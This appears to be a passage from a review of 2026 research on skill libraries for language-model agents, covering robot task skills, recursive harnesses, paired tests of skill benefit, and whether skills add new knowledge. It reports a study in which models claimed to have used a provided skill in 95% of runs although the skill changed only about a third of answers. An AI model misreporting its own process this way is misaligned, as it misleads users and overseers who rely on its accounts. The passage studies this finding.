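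The main test used ten simulated household tasks, each from four starting arrangements that differed from the one the skill came from. This gave 40 runs per model.

| Model | First-attempt success, no skills | With skills | Average minutes, no skills | With skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.5% | 97.5% | 18.5 | 17.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.5% | 52.5% | 94.5 | 35.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 85.0% | 97.5% | 34.8 | 12.5 |
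| Opus 5 | 60.0% | 80.0% | 80.9 | 22.3 |

These gains are mostly evidence that a robot can repeat a task, since every model first picked the skill from that same task. Xie and colleagues therefore also gave two models only a skill from a related task, such as putting two cans in a basket when the new task was to put cheese and butter there. Sol's first-attempt success rose from 30% to 44%, and its average time fell from 86 to 66 minutes. Opus's average time fell from 77 to 44 minutes, but its first-attempt success fell from 60% to 56%. Each figure comes from 50 runs, so Opus succeeded in only two fewer. The average times include failed runs, so giving up early makes an agent look faster.

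Adding skills from other tasks to the same-task skill raised first-attempt success by 5 to 12.5 points for three models but lowered it from 67.5% to 52.5% for Sol.

Skills also worked for models that had not written them. Kimi K3 succeeded on its first attempt in 12% of runs without skills, and in 42% to 66% with same-task skills from one of the other four models. On a physical robot, Sol completed 4 of 30 trials alone and 21 of 30 with skills written by Astra. Sol and Astra have different weights, so the gain must have come through the package. These results don't show which part of the package mattered. Xie and colleagues note that they recorded which skills a model selected, but not which code or advice it then used.

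Removing the code from the packages made little difference to first-attempt success for three models. Sol, however, succeeded 67.5% of the time with code in the package and 15% with only text, which is below its 27.5% with no skill at all. This seems to contradict Feng and colleagues, who found that text transfers better. But RoboSkill supplies code together with written advice and draws its packages from successful attempts, while Feng and colleagues stored the two formats separately and kept skills from failed tasks.

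### Combining through the program around the model

Code can also combine skills. A harness connects a language model to its tools and controls what the model reads. In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) studied a harness called the Recursive Language Model, which keeps a long input outside the main model's context. The main model writes code that cuts the input into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh copy of the model and puts the answers together. Each copy gets a short, familiar job, however long the whole task is. This is functional composition, and anyone can read the program that connects the parts.

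The researchers trained the main model by reinforcement learning on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. With this harness, scores on the long versions closely followed scores on the short ones. The same model without a harness often did better on the short versions, but much less of its improvement carried over. A strategy could also carry over to a new subject, such as from classifying questions to classifying spam. The programs for the long tasks resembled successful ones from training. Where the researchers could check the small jobs, accuracy was similarly high in both settings.

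This kind of transfer depends on the tasks sharing a structure. On eight harder benchmarks that didn't share the training tasks' structure, the same training raised the average score of one model, Qwen3.8-27B, only from 46.1 to 48.5.

In another experiment, a written instruction was not enough to make a model combine what it could already do, but training helped. The researchers picked 87 tasks that a further-trained version of Qwen3.8-27B solved 97.5% of the time and had it attempt four in a row. If success on each task were independent, it should have finished about 90% of the sequences, but it finished 55.2%. A hint to solve one task and then hand the rest to a fresh copy lowered this to 47.2%, while training on examples of the same strategy raised it to 77.5%.

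### Whether a retrieved skill helped

An agent may retrieve a skill and succeed on a task it would have solved anyway. According to *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents* (2026), an agent that learns only from successful runs with skills ends up loading skills almost always, without succeeding more often.

Cho and Park (2026), in *Skill Following*, ran 17 models twice on each task, with and without access to a skill library. A common shortcut is to run the models once, with the library, and compare tasks where they retrieved a skill with tasks where they did not. On 80 short programming problems, this comparison made skills look helpful for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, which was 6.2 points more accurate when it retrieved one. But on the problems where it retrieved a skill, it scored 15.6 points higher with the library switched off. It probably retrieved skills mostly for easier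 problems. The samples are small, since the models retrieved skills for only some of the 80 problems, but several models showed the same reversal.

An agent's own account of whether it used a skill is not reliable enough to replace this comparison. Hu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Use or Skill Theater?*, gave twelve models logic problems with a written procedure and asked afterwards whether they had used it. The models claimed to have used the skill in 95% of runs, but removing it changed the answer in only about a third. The answer was no more likely to depend on the skill when the model claimed to have used it than when it did not. A second language model that read the reasoning was no better at judging whether the skill had mattered.

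Hu and colleagues also swapped the names and contents of skills. GPT-5.4-mini solved 29% of the problems without a skill, and the correct procedure raised this by 52 points. The gain was 50 points when the same procedure carried another skill's name, but it disappeared when a different procedure carried the correct name. The gain therefore came from the skill's content. A skill can influence the model without changing its answer, because the model may follow the skill to an answer it would have reached another way.

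### New knowledge or a reminder

Even when a paired test shows that a skill helped, the model may already have known everything in it. Jiang and colleagues had a language model compare runs with and without skills and label how each skill had worked. In 65.7% of cases the skill supplied a usable order of steps or checks, and in only 4.5% did it supply facts that the agent lacked. They also mixed the right skill in with others. As the pool grew from 5 to 100 skills, the share of opened skills that were the right ones fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, while task success went from 36.4% to 39.3%. The agents often opened the right skill along with many wrong ones, so the low share does not mean that they ignored it, but success did not depend on avoiding the wrong ones.

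Sha, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillCenter*, separated reminders from new knowledge more directly. They gave four models familiar programming and data tasks, with either retrieved skills or irrelevant skills of similar length. The models did no better with retrieved skills than with irrelevant ones, and neither kind improved on having no skills. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 87% without skills, 83% with retrieved skills and 84% with irrelevant ones, so the extra text probably distracted it.

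The researchers then wrote 260 small tasks that each depended on an arbitrary rule, such as an invented checksum, which no model could have known or guessed. All four models failed every time without the rule, but solved 72% to 100% of the tasks they attempted when they could read it. A written skill can therefore add something that a model's weights lack, although following a short rule is a narrower ability than reusing a procedure such as grasping. The models still differed in how well they used the rule. GPT-5 mini solved every task with it, while Claude Haiku 4.5 failed more than a quarter of them.
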